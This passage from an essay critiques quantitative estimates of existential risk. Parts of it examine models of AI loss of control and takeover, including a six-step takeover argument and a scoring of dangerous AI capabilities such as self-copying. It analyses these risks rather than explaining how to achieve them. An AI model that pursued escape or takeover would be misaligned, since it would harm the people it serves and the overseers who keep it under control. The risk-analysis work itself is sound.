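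The appendix also shows why the similarity between the 12.8% result and other expert estimates means little. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 and the AI Impacts survey are among the sources for the inputs, and both appear again in the table that compares the result with expert opinion, so some agreement was likely from the start.

### A mislabelled severity score

The preprint also gives an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. It describes this score as conditional on a loss of control, so the score should measure how bad things would be if control had been lost. The low score supposedly shows that further safeguards would limit the damage.

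The method section gives a different calculation. The program multiplies the probability of losing control by the chance that the safeguards against each of six consequences fail. It then multiplies each result by a severity rating and adds them up. Without the first factor, the most likely values give:

| Consequence | Chance after loss of control | Severity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse of infrastructure | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
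| Economic and social breakdown | 27.5% | 7 | 1.93 |
| Resource shortages | 22.5% | 8 | 1.80 |
| Permanent non-human values | 39% | 9 | 3.51 |
| Disempowerment or extinction | 22.8% | 10 | 2.28 |
| Cascading global failures | 27.5% | 10 | 2.75 |
| Total | | | 14.06 |

Multiplying 14.06 by 12.8% gives 1.80, close to the published score of 1.85. The published score therefore already includes the 87% chance that humanity never loses control, so it isn't conditional on losing control. The conditional score is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the model adds the severities of consequences that may happen together.

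The score's interval is also oddly narrow. It runs from 1.75 to 1.96, about 6% either side of the middle, whereas the interval for the probability of losing control extends about 12% either side. If each draw had multiplied the severity by its own probability of losing control, the score would have varied by at least as much as the probability did. The program may instead have used a fixed probability of 12.8% for every draw.

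The corrected figures are much less reassuring. After a loss of control, at least one of the six consequences would happen about 85% of the time, if they were independent. Disempowerment or extinction would happen about 23% of the time, so the overall probability of either is 2.9%, far below the 12.8% that the preprint compares with Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe. Including the permanent lock-in of non-human values, which many people would also count as existential, would narrow the gap.

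### Keeping the experts' disagreement

The 2023 model that treats an AI catastrophe as a chain of six probabilities handles expert disagreement much better. The model, built in the software Analytica, takes its six steps from an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The first step is whether anyone can build a sufficiently capable AI, and the last is whether its takeover would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's own probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5%.

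The modellers added estimates from a group of reviewers. Users can see each reviewer's answer separately, give some reviewers more weight than others, or enter their own numbers. Half of the model's fitted distribution for the total risk lies below 1%, and a tenth lies above 15%. This spread describes the state of opinion far better than an interval of 11.3% to 14.4%.

A few reviewers were reluctant to accept the division into six steps, and their totals are blank. The distribution is calculated from answers to the six questions, so its spread doesn't reflect their doubts about the structure.

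The modellers explain how the median could easily mislead users. As they add uncertainty around each of Carlsmith's probabilities, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, which could make greater uncertainty seem safer. But the mean, which determines the overall chance of catastrophe, barely changes. Adding uncertainty instead raises the median risk if the model lists six things that must go right for humanity to survive.

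The result still depends on drawing the six answers independently. The modellers state the relevant rule:

average of *xy* = average of *x* × average of *y* + covariance of *x* and *y*

If people who think one step is likely tend to think the others are likely too, the covariance is positive and independent draws make the average product too low, as they did for the four layers of safety. If half the reviewers gave every step 90% and the other half gave every step 30%, the products of their estimates would average 27%, but independent draws would give 4.7%. Ignoring shared errors narrows the interval when a model adds probabilities, and when a model multiplies them it also changes the average.

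This may partly explain why the median of the reviewers' own totals is 9.15%, while half of the fitted distribution lies below 1%. Each draw could instead use all six answers from one randomly chosen reviewer, as in the example with five forecasters. That would avoid the problem, but the resulting distribution would be uneven because there are so few reviewers.

Unlike most models, this one also allows for the chance that its whole structure is wrong. Users can include general reasons for trusting or doubting the argument, such as the poor record of long-range technological forecasts, and choose how much weight to give them compared with the six steps. These weights are subjective, but they are visible.

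### Turning a score into a probability

In *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, Gomez tried to connect the risk from AI to the tests companies run on their models. She built the simulation in four weeks as a project for a 2024 course by BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety.

Her program gives an AI model two scores. One adds up its dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy itself, and the other adds up protective measures. Each item has a weight for its importance. The program then subtracts the protection score *R* from the capability score *D* and converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve:

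risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(D − R − T)))

The threshold *T* determines where the risk starts to rise quickly, and *k* determines how steeply it rises. The program repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different capability and protection values.

For the AI of the time, the median estimated risk was 1 in 60.5 million. For an imagined future in which capabilities have grown but protection hasn't, it was 14.5%, and individual draws ranged from 1.2% to 80.9%. Gomez compares the results with accident rates for nuclear reactors and aircraft and finds that the risk from the AI of the time was lower than either.

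That comparison doesn't work, because the curve's output isn't a measured probability. The curve converts any difference between two scores into a number between 0 and 1, and that number depends heavily on *k*, which Gomez chose. Halving *k* would change the median from 1 in 60.5 million to about 1 in 7,800, and would raise the median for the imagined future from 14.5% to 29%. Reactor and aircraft engineers can check their estimates against records of accidents and component failures, but there are no recorded catastrophic losses of control over AI, so *k* can't be based on such records.

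Adding up the scores can also let strong protection against one danger cancel out an unrelated danger that has no protection. Gomez acknowledges this problem and suggests linking each capability to the measures that address it. She also says that she set the protection values and all the weights herself. The capability values came from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 1.0, which is now several generations old.

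Her approach is more useful for finding out why people disagree. Two people with very different estimates of the risk from AI could each fill in the inputs and see whether they disagree about what AI will be able to do or about how well the protective measures will work. They wouldn't need to believe the final percentage to do this.

### Questions to ask about any model

1. What event does each probability describe, and by what date? Do all the results describe the same kind of event?
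2. How did the modeller choose the headline figure, and what were the other results?
3. Does each yearly rate really cover one year?
4. Does the program ever put several risks in the same simulated future? If so, can one change the probability of another?
5. Could one mistaken belief make many of the inputs too high or too low together? If so, does the program draw those inputs together?
6. Is the interval much narrower than the disagreement among the experts, or than the range in the model's own sensitivity test?
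7. How much does the answer change if the modeller doubles or halves a setting that has no evidence behind it, such as a time limit or the steepness of a curve?
8. Do the estimates that supposedly confirm the result also appear among its inputs?
9. Can someone with a calculator get close to the main result from the published inputs?

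## Whether the probabilities mean anything

A simulation can pass all of those checks and still give a total that nobody should believe. The 12.7% for risks A and B could be a long-run frequency, a summary of somebody's beliefs, or the consequence of a set of assumptions, and whether it means anything depends on which of these it is.

### Frequency, belief or consequence

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days can check those forecasts by counting the wet days. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened to humanity and would leave no one to do the counting. The program produces a frequency, but only of catastrophes in its simulated centuries.

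Geologists can estimate some inputs, such as how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt, from the craters and ash left behind. But adding opinions about AI makes the total mostly opinion, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. The geological record also lacks any catastrophe that would have prevented humans from existing. Beard and colleagues discuss this gap as an "anthropic shadow" and say most estimates ignore it.

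If 12.7% is a degree of belief, evidence should change it. When evidence is scarce, the estimate stays close to the person's starting point, and starting points differ enormously. One source of starting points is the doomsday argument, which uses our position in human history to estimate how much of it remains. Beard and colleagues report one version that gives humanity a less than 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years, and another that gives it a 20% chance of dying out within a century. At a constant rate, 2.5% over 5,100 years is about 0.05% a century, 400 times lower than the second version's estimate.

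It may also be unclear whose belief the number is. Suppose three experts give these answers about AI:

| | Powerful AI arrives | Extinction if it arrives | Extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 5% |

A model that multiplies the median answers to the two questions gives 50% × 50% = 25%. None of the experts believes that figure, which is five times the median of their own totals.

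It is safest to read the 12.7% as a consequence of assumptions. If risk A has a probability of 10%, risk B has 3% and they are independent, the probability of at least one occurring is 12.7%, whatever actually happens to humanity. Anyone who accepts these assumptions should also accept the total, and readers can replace any they reject. The drawback is that readers can't learn anything about the world from the result until they decide whether the assumptions are true.

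Beard and colleagues generally interpret estimates as conditional on people continuing to reduce risks about as much as they do now. If governments do more because of an alarming estimate, humanity's survival wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong.

### Reasons to build a model anyway

A model can expose contradictions. Without one, a person can believe that AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe this century and that the risk from all causes is 8%. A program that counts scenarios can't produce both figures. At least one must be wrong, though the model doesn't show which, and consistent beliefs may still be false.

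Asking for the inputs also forces people to give reasons. Beard and colleagues describe David Manheim's interviews with infectious disease experts, who tended to deny that a natural disease could kill a billion people. He asked what would make this impossible and which properties such a disease would need. Only one expert still ruled it out, now on the grounds that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

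The main argument for using rough numbers is that some decisions can't wait for better estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers also had no large statistical trials to draw on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to using imprecise and contested probabilities.

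People can often make a decision without a precise probability. Suppose a safeguard would halve A's probability, and society would pay its price to reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard is worth buying if A's probability is above 0.2%. Someone who puts A at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% can therefore agree to buy it, while someone who puts it at 0.01% would refuse. This calculation doesn't require a simulation, but one becomes useful if the safeguard also changes B's probability.

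Beard and colleagues informally rated ten ways of estimating existential risk, and each scored low on something. These are six of them:

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models based on past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
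| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

A simulation of interacting risks most resembles a Bayesian network, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. If its inputs come from an opinion survey, its results deserve no more trust than the survey, even if its structure is rigorous. Beard and colleagues recommend much wider use of structured panels, in which experts explain their answers, see one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

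### Hunches with percent signs

In September 2026, the journalist Amanda Shendruk responded to Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Nobody has measured anything, she writes, so people have to rely on the expert's reputation instead of data. She is criticizing individual estimates for AI rather than simulations, but a simulation needs an AI input, and there is no better source for one. Every source on AI that Beard and colleagues reviewed relied at least partly on opinion.

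She also rejects pooling experts' estimates, because she thinks combining baseless numbers only produces another baseless number. This is right only if the experts know nothing relevant. Suppose 101 people each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each person has a 50% chance, the majority does no better than a coin flip. If a shared bias cuts each person's chance to 45%, the majority is right only 16% of the time. Pooling strengthens whatever knowledge or bias the group has, and nobody can check whether experts on extinction are informed or biased.

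Her objection is a reason not to present 12.7% as a measured value. But it doesn't show that people should ignore the danger, because ignoring it is only sensible if the probability is low, and the belief that it's low is also a hunch.

### Why estimates differ so much

In one survey, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal suggests that the range is this wide partly because the question has no natural limits. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is above 10,000 and below a few billion, but a probability can be as small as anyone likes.

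Another problem is that people assume a moderate probability is a cautious one. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to rule out a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 700 times lower. The wording of a question can distort answers even more. When a survey asked the public for odds instead of percentages, their answers fell by six orders of magnitude.

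Even a large dataset can leave the probability of extinction very uncertain. The deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks recorded over fifty years follow a power law. Extending it to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism in the next fifty years. But the data cover only three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers seven more. The power law's exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the fifty years. Over seven orders of magnitude, that difference changes the estimate by a factor of 10^(1.5 × 7), or about 30 billion.

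Errors also accumulate when forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive steps. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. As titotal points out, Silver probably went wrong by treating the stages as unrelated. If Trump's chance was equally likely to be 80% at every stage or 20% at every stage, as in the example of the four safety layers, his chance of surviving all six was 13%.

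titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to be informative. One reply is that the low answers hardly matter to the average. If there is a one in twenty chance that the expert who said 1 in 10 is right, the overall probability is at least 0.5%, even if everyone else's figure is effectively zero. For a danger of this size, 0.5% within five years would justify a great deal of effort.

That reply gives a lot of influence to whoever names the highest probability. This problem is usually called Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous disaster can justify almost any demand. *Big Bang, Low Bar* considers the worry irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". But titotal argues that the claimed probabilities are unreliable, so their size can't settle the matter. It would help to have a reason to give the expert who said 1 in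 10 a 1 in 20 chance of being right, rather than 1 in a million.

### Values and missing events

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, judge existing approaches to existential risk "not yet fit for purpose". They object partly because a definition can contain a moral view. Under Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it dies in a nuclear war, and also if it lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. A simulation that uses this definition would count both futures as catastrophes in the same total, although many people would consider the second a success.

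A modeller can answer this complaint by reporting extinction, collapse and stagnation separately, so that readers can ignore any outcome they don't regard as a loss. The other complaints are harder to answer. In the 2024 version, Cremer and Kemp criticise simplistic models that list threats, and decisions based on expected value (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability). They also warn that the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good. A model with common causes and recovery times goes somewhat beyond a list of threats, but it can't show whether an emergency power meant to prevent one catastrophe would make another more likely unless the modeller includes that link.

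A simulation may leave out some events because nobody has imagined them. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, analysts can't list all the relevant events, let alone assign them probabilities, and that probability then loses much of its meaning. Ord included an entry for unforeseen human-made risks, at 1 in 30. That is enough for a simple sum, but in a simulation the modeller must also decide how an unknown event is correlated with nuclear war and how long the world would take to recover from the unknown event, with nothing to base either answer on.

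*Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts systematically invent plausible disasters, then assign losses and probabilities to each. This should reduce the number of surprises, but Shendruk's objection would apply to these probabilities as much as to any others.

### The optimizer's curse

AI ranks first on most lists of existential risks and is among the risks with the least evidence. This makes its estimated probability especially vulnerable to the optimizer's curse, because large overestimates are most common where evidence is weakest.

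The size of the correction depends on the true probabilities of the risks. Suppose a typical proposed threat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying humanity, and about two-thirds of threats are within a factor of ten of that. An expert estimates one speculative risk at 10% and one well-studied risk at 1%. The expert's estimates are usually within a factor of 100 of the truth for speculative risks and within a factor of about three for well-studied ones.

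The best correction moves each estimate towards 1 in 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the distance that survives is:

share kept = 1 / (1 + σ²)

Here σ is the typical error in factors of ten, which is 2 for the speculative risk and 0.5 for the well-studied one. The speculative estimate therefore keeps a fifth of its distance from 1 in 1,000, and the well-studied estimate keeps four-fifths:

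| | Speculative risk | Well-studied risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's estimate | 10% | 1% |
| Median after correction | 0.25% | 0.63% |
| Mean after correction | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The well-studied risk now has the higher median, but the speculative risk still has the higher mean, because its estimate is so uncertain that it leaves some chance the risk is high. A simulation's total depends on the means. On these numbers, correcting for the curse cuts the speculative risk to about a fifth of its original size, but it still ranks first.

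The correction depends on an assumed probability for a typical threat, which nobody knows. If that probability were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the speculative risk's mean would fall to about 0.05%. The argument is good evidence that the highest estimate is probably too high, but it doesn't show by how much. An expert may also have already lowered the estimate out of caution, in which case correcting it again would make it too low.

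People who estimate only the risk from AI can still be subject to the optimizer's curse, even if they ranked nothing themselves. They were probably asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because earlier rankings had put AI first. The total for all risks is less susceptible. If each estimate is right on average, underestimates elsewhere in the list balance the overestimate at the top, provided that the underestimated risks are on the list.

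### When the model is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a formula that allows for a flaw in the argument behind an estimate. Write X for the catastrophe and S for a sound argument. Then:

P(X) = P(X if S) × P(S) + P(X if not S) × P(not S)

Suppose a model puts the chance of two catastrophes striking together at one in a million. The model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk is 1%:

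0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

The overall probability is about one in 10,000, compared with the model's estimate of one in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the model until it gave one in a billion would barely change the total.

A 1% chance of error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time, even though a mistake can kill. Audits have found errors in 88% of spreadsheets. The apparent mistake in Bennu's yearly impact risk was not caught before publication.

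Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by multiplying the chances that its theory, model and calculations are each correct. For a simulation of existential risks, a modeller might guess 90% for the theory, 50% for the model and 95% for the calculations. The argument would then have only a 43% chance of being sound.

An estimate as high as 12.7% could be too high or too low if the model is wrong. If the model has a 43% chance of being sound, the total risk lies between 5%, if a flawed model means no risk at all, and 63%, if it means certain disaster. Doubt about an argument raises very low estimates, because almost any alternative is higher, but Ord and colleagues accept that it doesn't raise every estimate.

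A flaw in a safety argument doesn't mean the danger is real. Physicists once put the risk that a particle collider would convert the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than 2 in a billion a year. The argument took about thirty steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth's survival so far, which anyone able to make the argument would have observed, however high the risk. They corrected the flaw and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year.

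The weak point of the formula is the risk of disaster if the model is wrong. It was 1% in the example, but no model produced that number. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use, and suggest working backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running a collider that could kill 6.5 billion people. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below about 0.15%, and physicists can then debate whether it is.

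Adding a second, independent argument helps more than refining the first. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in 10,000. Two simulations that both take their inputs from Ord's table aren't independent, because one bad estimate in the table would affect both.

### What can be tested

Programmers can test the code by running cases with known answers, such as two independent risks of 10% and 3%. Ord and colleagues think that having other people repeat the calculation is the most effective way to remove many errors. Neither method shows that the inputs are right.

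A model that also predicts how often smaller disasters occur can be tested against the historical record. Near misses add more evidence. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size that have a 0.4% chance of hitting Earth each year. A century would probably pass without a strike, and an analyst who saw none might conclude that the risk was negligible. But a target ten times as wide as the Earth has a hundred times the area, so about 40 such asteroids should cross it in a century, ignoring the pull of gravity. Counting them would give a good estimate of the risk.

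This works because the ratio of near misses to hits can be calculated from geometry. Historians can count nuclear crises, but nobody knows what fraction of them lead to nuclear war. If one analyst thinks one crisis in ten does and another thinks one in a thousand does, they will draw very different conclusions from the same list.

Forecasters' records can show who deserves more weight, at least on short-range questions. Beard and colleagues report that superforecasters did much worse when predicting more than 12 months ahead, and they see no obvious way to turn skill at short-term questions into skill at long-term ones. Low probabilities are also hard to check at any range. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 38 independent events, the number of tournament questions resolved so far, there is a 68% chance that none will happen if the forecaster is right and a 96% chance if the true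 probability is 0.1%. Seeing none happen would therefore barely distinguish the two probabilities. Even if 1% were correct, it would take about 300 such questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event.

A modeller can also fit a model to the early part of a historical record, then test how well it predicts the rest. This would expose a model that only describes the years it was fitted to. But a modeller who already knows the later part of the record may choose a structure that suits it. The risks also change over time. Laboratories have become more careful, which lowers the risk of an accidental pandemic, while air travel, dense cities and factory farms may have raised the risk of a natural one.

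Success in these tests transfers only partly, because extinction requires an extra step:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction if a catastrophe occurs)

Evidence about smaller disasters bears mainly on the first factor, the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose testing established beyond doubt that this chance is 9% this century. If the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, the risk of extinction would still range from 0.09% to 2.7%, a thirtyfold difference.

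### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A modeller who can't defend a single number can publish a range. Suppose A's probability is between 5% and 15%, B's is between 1% and 5%, and nobody knows how they depend on each other. Total risk is then at least 5%, which occurs if A's probability is at its lowest and B happens only when A does. It is at most 20%, which occurs if both probabilities are at their highest and A and B never happen together. Unlike a distribution, the range doesn't imply that the middle is more likely than the ends.

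Combining the worst value of every input can exaggerate the uncertainty, because several extremes are less likely to occur together than any one of them alone. With ten risks, the range may become too wide to use. But extremes coincide more often when inputs share errors, so a modeller shouldn't narrow the range by assuming that the errors will cancel out.

Imprecise probabilities let a person leave some belief unassigned. Beard and colleagues describe someone who thinks the evidence on human adaptability supports a 30% chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and a 10% chance that it doesn't. The person assigns the other 60% to neither outcome because the evidence doesn't favour either. The probability of extinction then lies between 10% and 70%. With an ordinary probability, the person would have to divide the 60% between the two outcomes, and a reader couldn't tell the guess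 from the evidence.

In a working paper, Rowe and Beard suggest reporting a measure of confidence alongside the probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) already does this. It uses words such as "likely" for the probability of a finding and separate words for the strength of the evidence. A modeller could report a 12.7% risk with low confidence, meaning that new evidence could easily change the figure, not that the risk was low.

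The most prominent official attempt to decide which risks deserve a number came from RAND, an American research organisation. A 2022 law required the US government to assess six global threats, and Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reported what they could say about the likelihood of each:

| Threat | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years |
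| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| AI catastrophe | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

Willis and colleagues explain that evidence is too sparse to estimate probabilities for many of these threats, and that the true probability of nuclear war can't be known. They gave their own figures only for natural hazards and warming, but Ord estimates that AI and engineered pandemics are the largest named risks, so nobody could calculate a meaningful total from this table.

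Even the firmest figures measure how often a hazard occurs, not how likely it is to end humanity. A rate of one supereruption every 15,000 years is a chance of about 0.67% a century, while Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from supervolcanoes at 0.01% a century. Both figures can be right if about one supereruption in 67 would cause an existential catastrophe, but that fraction is a matter of judgement.

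Leaving out a probability for AI risk avoids false precision, but officials still have to decide how much to spend on reducing that risk. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, points out that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when analysts can quantify probabilities with reasonable confidence. When they can't, ignoring the possible catastrophe could seriously distort the result, because that treats its probability as zero.

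### Policies that work under several models

Another approach is to look for a policy that does reasonably well under all of the models, without deciding which one is right. Researchers call the general approach decision making under deep uncertainty. According to *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), the IPCC has drawn on it increasingly over the past 25 years to make use of scientific findings that matter for policy but carry low confidence.

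Suppose a government can afford one of three policies. It can halve A's probability, eliminate B, or keep the world from becoming fragile. Its advisers disagree about which of three models is correct. In one, A and B are independent. In another, both depend on whether the world is fragile, as in the earlier example. The last belongs to a sceptic who thinks A's probability is 0.1% instead of 10%, and independent of B's 3%. These are the percentage points by which each policy would reduce total risk:

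| Policy | Independent | Fragile world | Sceptic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve A | 4.85 | 4.65 | 0.05 |
| Eliminate B | 2.70 | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Keep the world stable | 0 | 6.35 | 0 |

Each policy is best under one of the models. To choose without assigning probabilities to the models, the government can calculate each policy's regret, the difference between its result and the best result available under the same model. Halving A has a regret of zero if the risks are independent, 1.70 points in the fragile world and 2.95 points if the sceptic is right. The worst regret is 4.05 points for eliminating B and 4.85 points for keeping the world stable, so a government that wants to minimise its worst regret would halve A.

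The table is also useful to someone who rejects the sceptic's view and wants to use probabilities. For that person, keeping the world stable is better than halving A only if they are more than 74% confident in the fragile-world model. People who disagree about exactly how confident to be may still agree on whether the figure is above 74%.

The choice of models still matters. Suppose an adviser adds one in which both catastrophes happen only in fragile worlds, where A has a probability of 50% and B of 15%. With a 20% chance of fragility, the marginals remain 10% and 3%. In this model, keeping the world stable would remove the whole 11.5% risk, while halving A would remove 4.25 percentage points. The worst regret from halving A rises to 7.25 points, so keeping the world stable becomes the better choice, with a worst regret of 4.85. The method does not account for how plausible the new model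 is, so whoever chooses the models can determine the policy.
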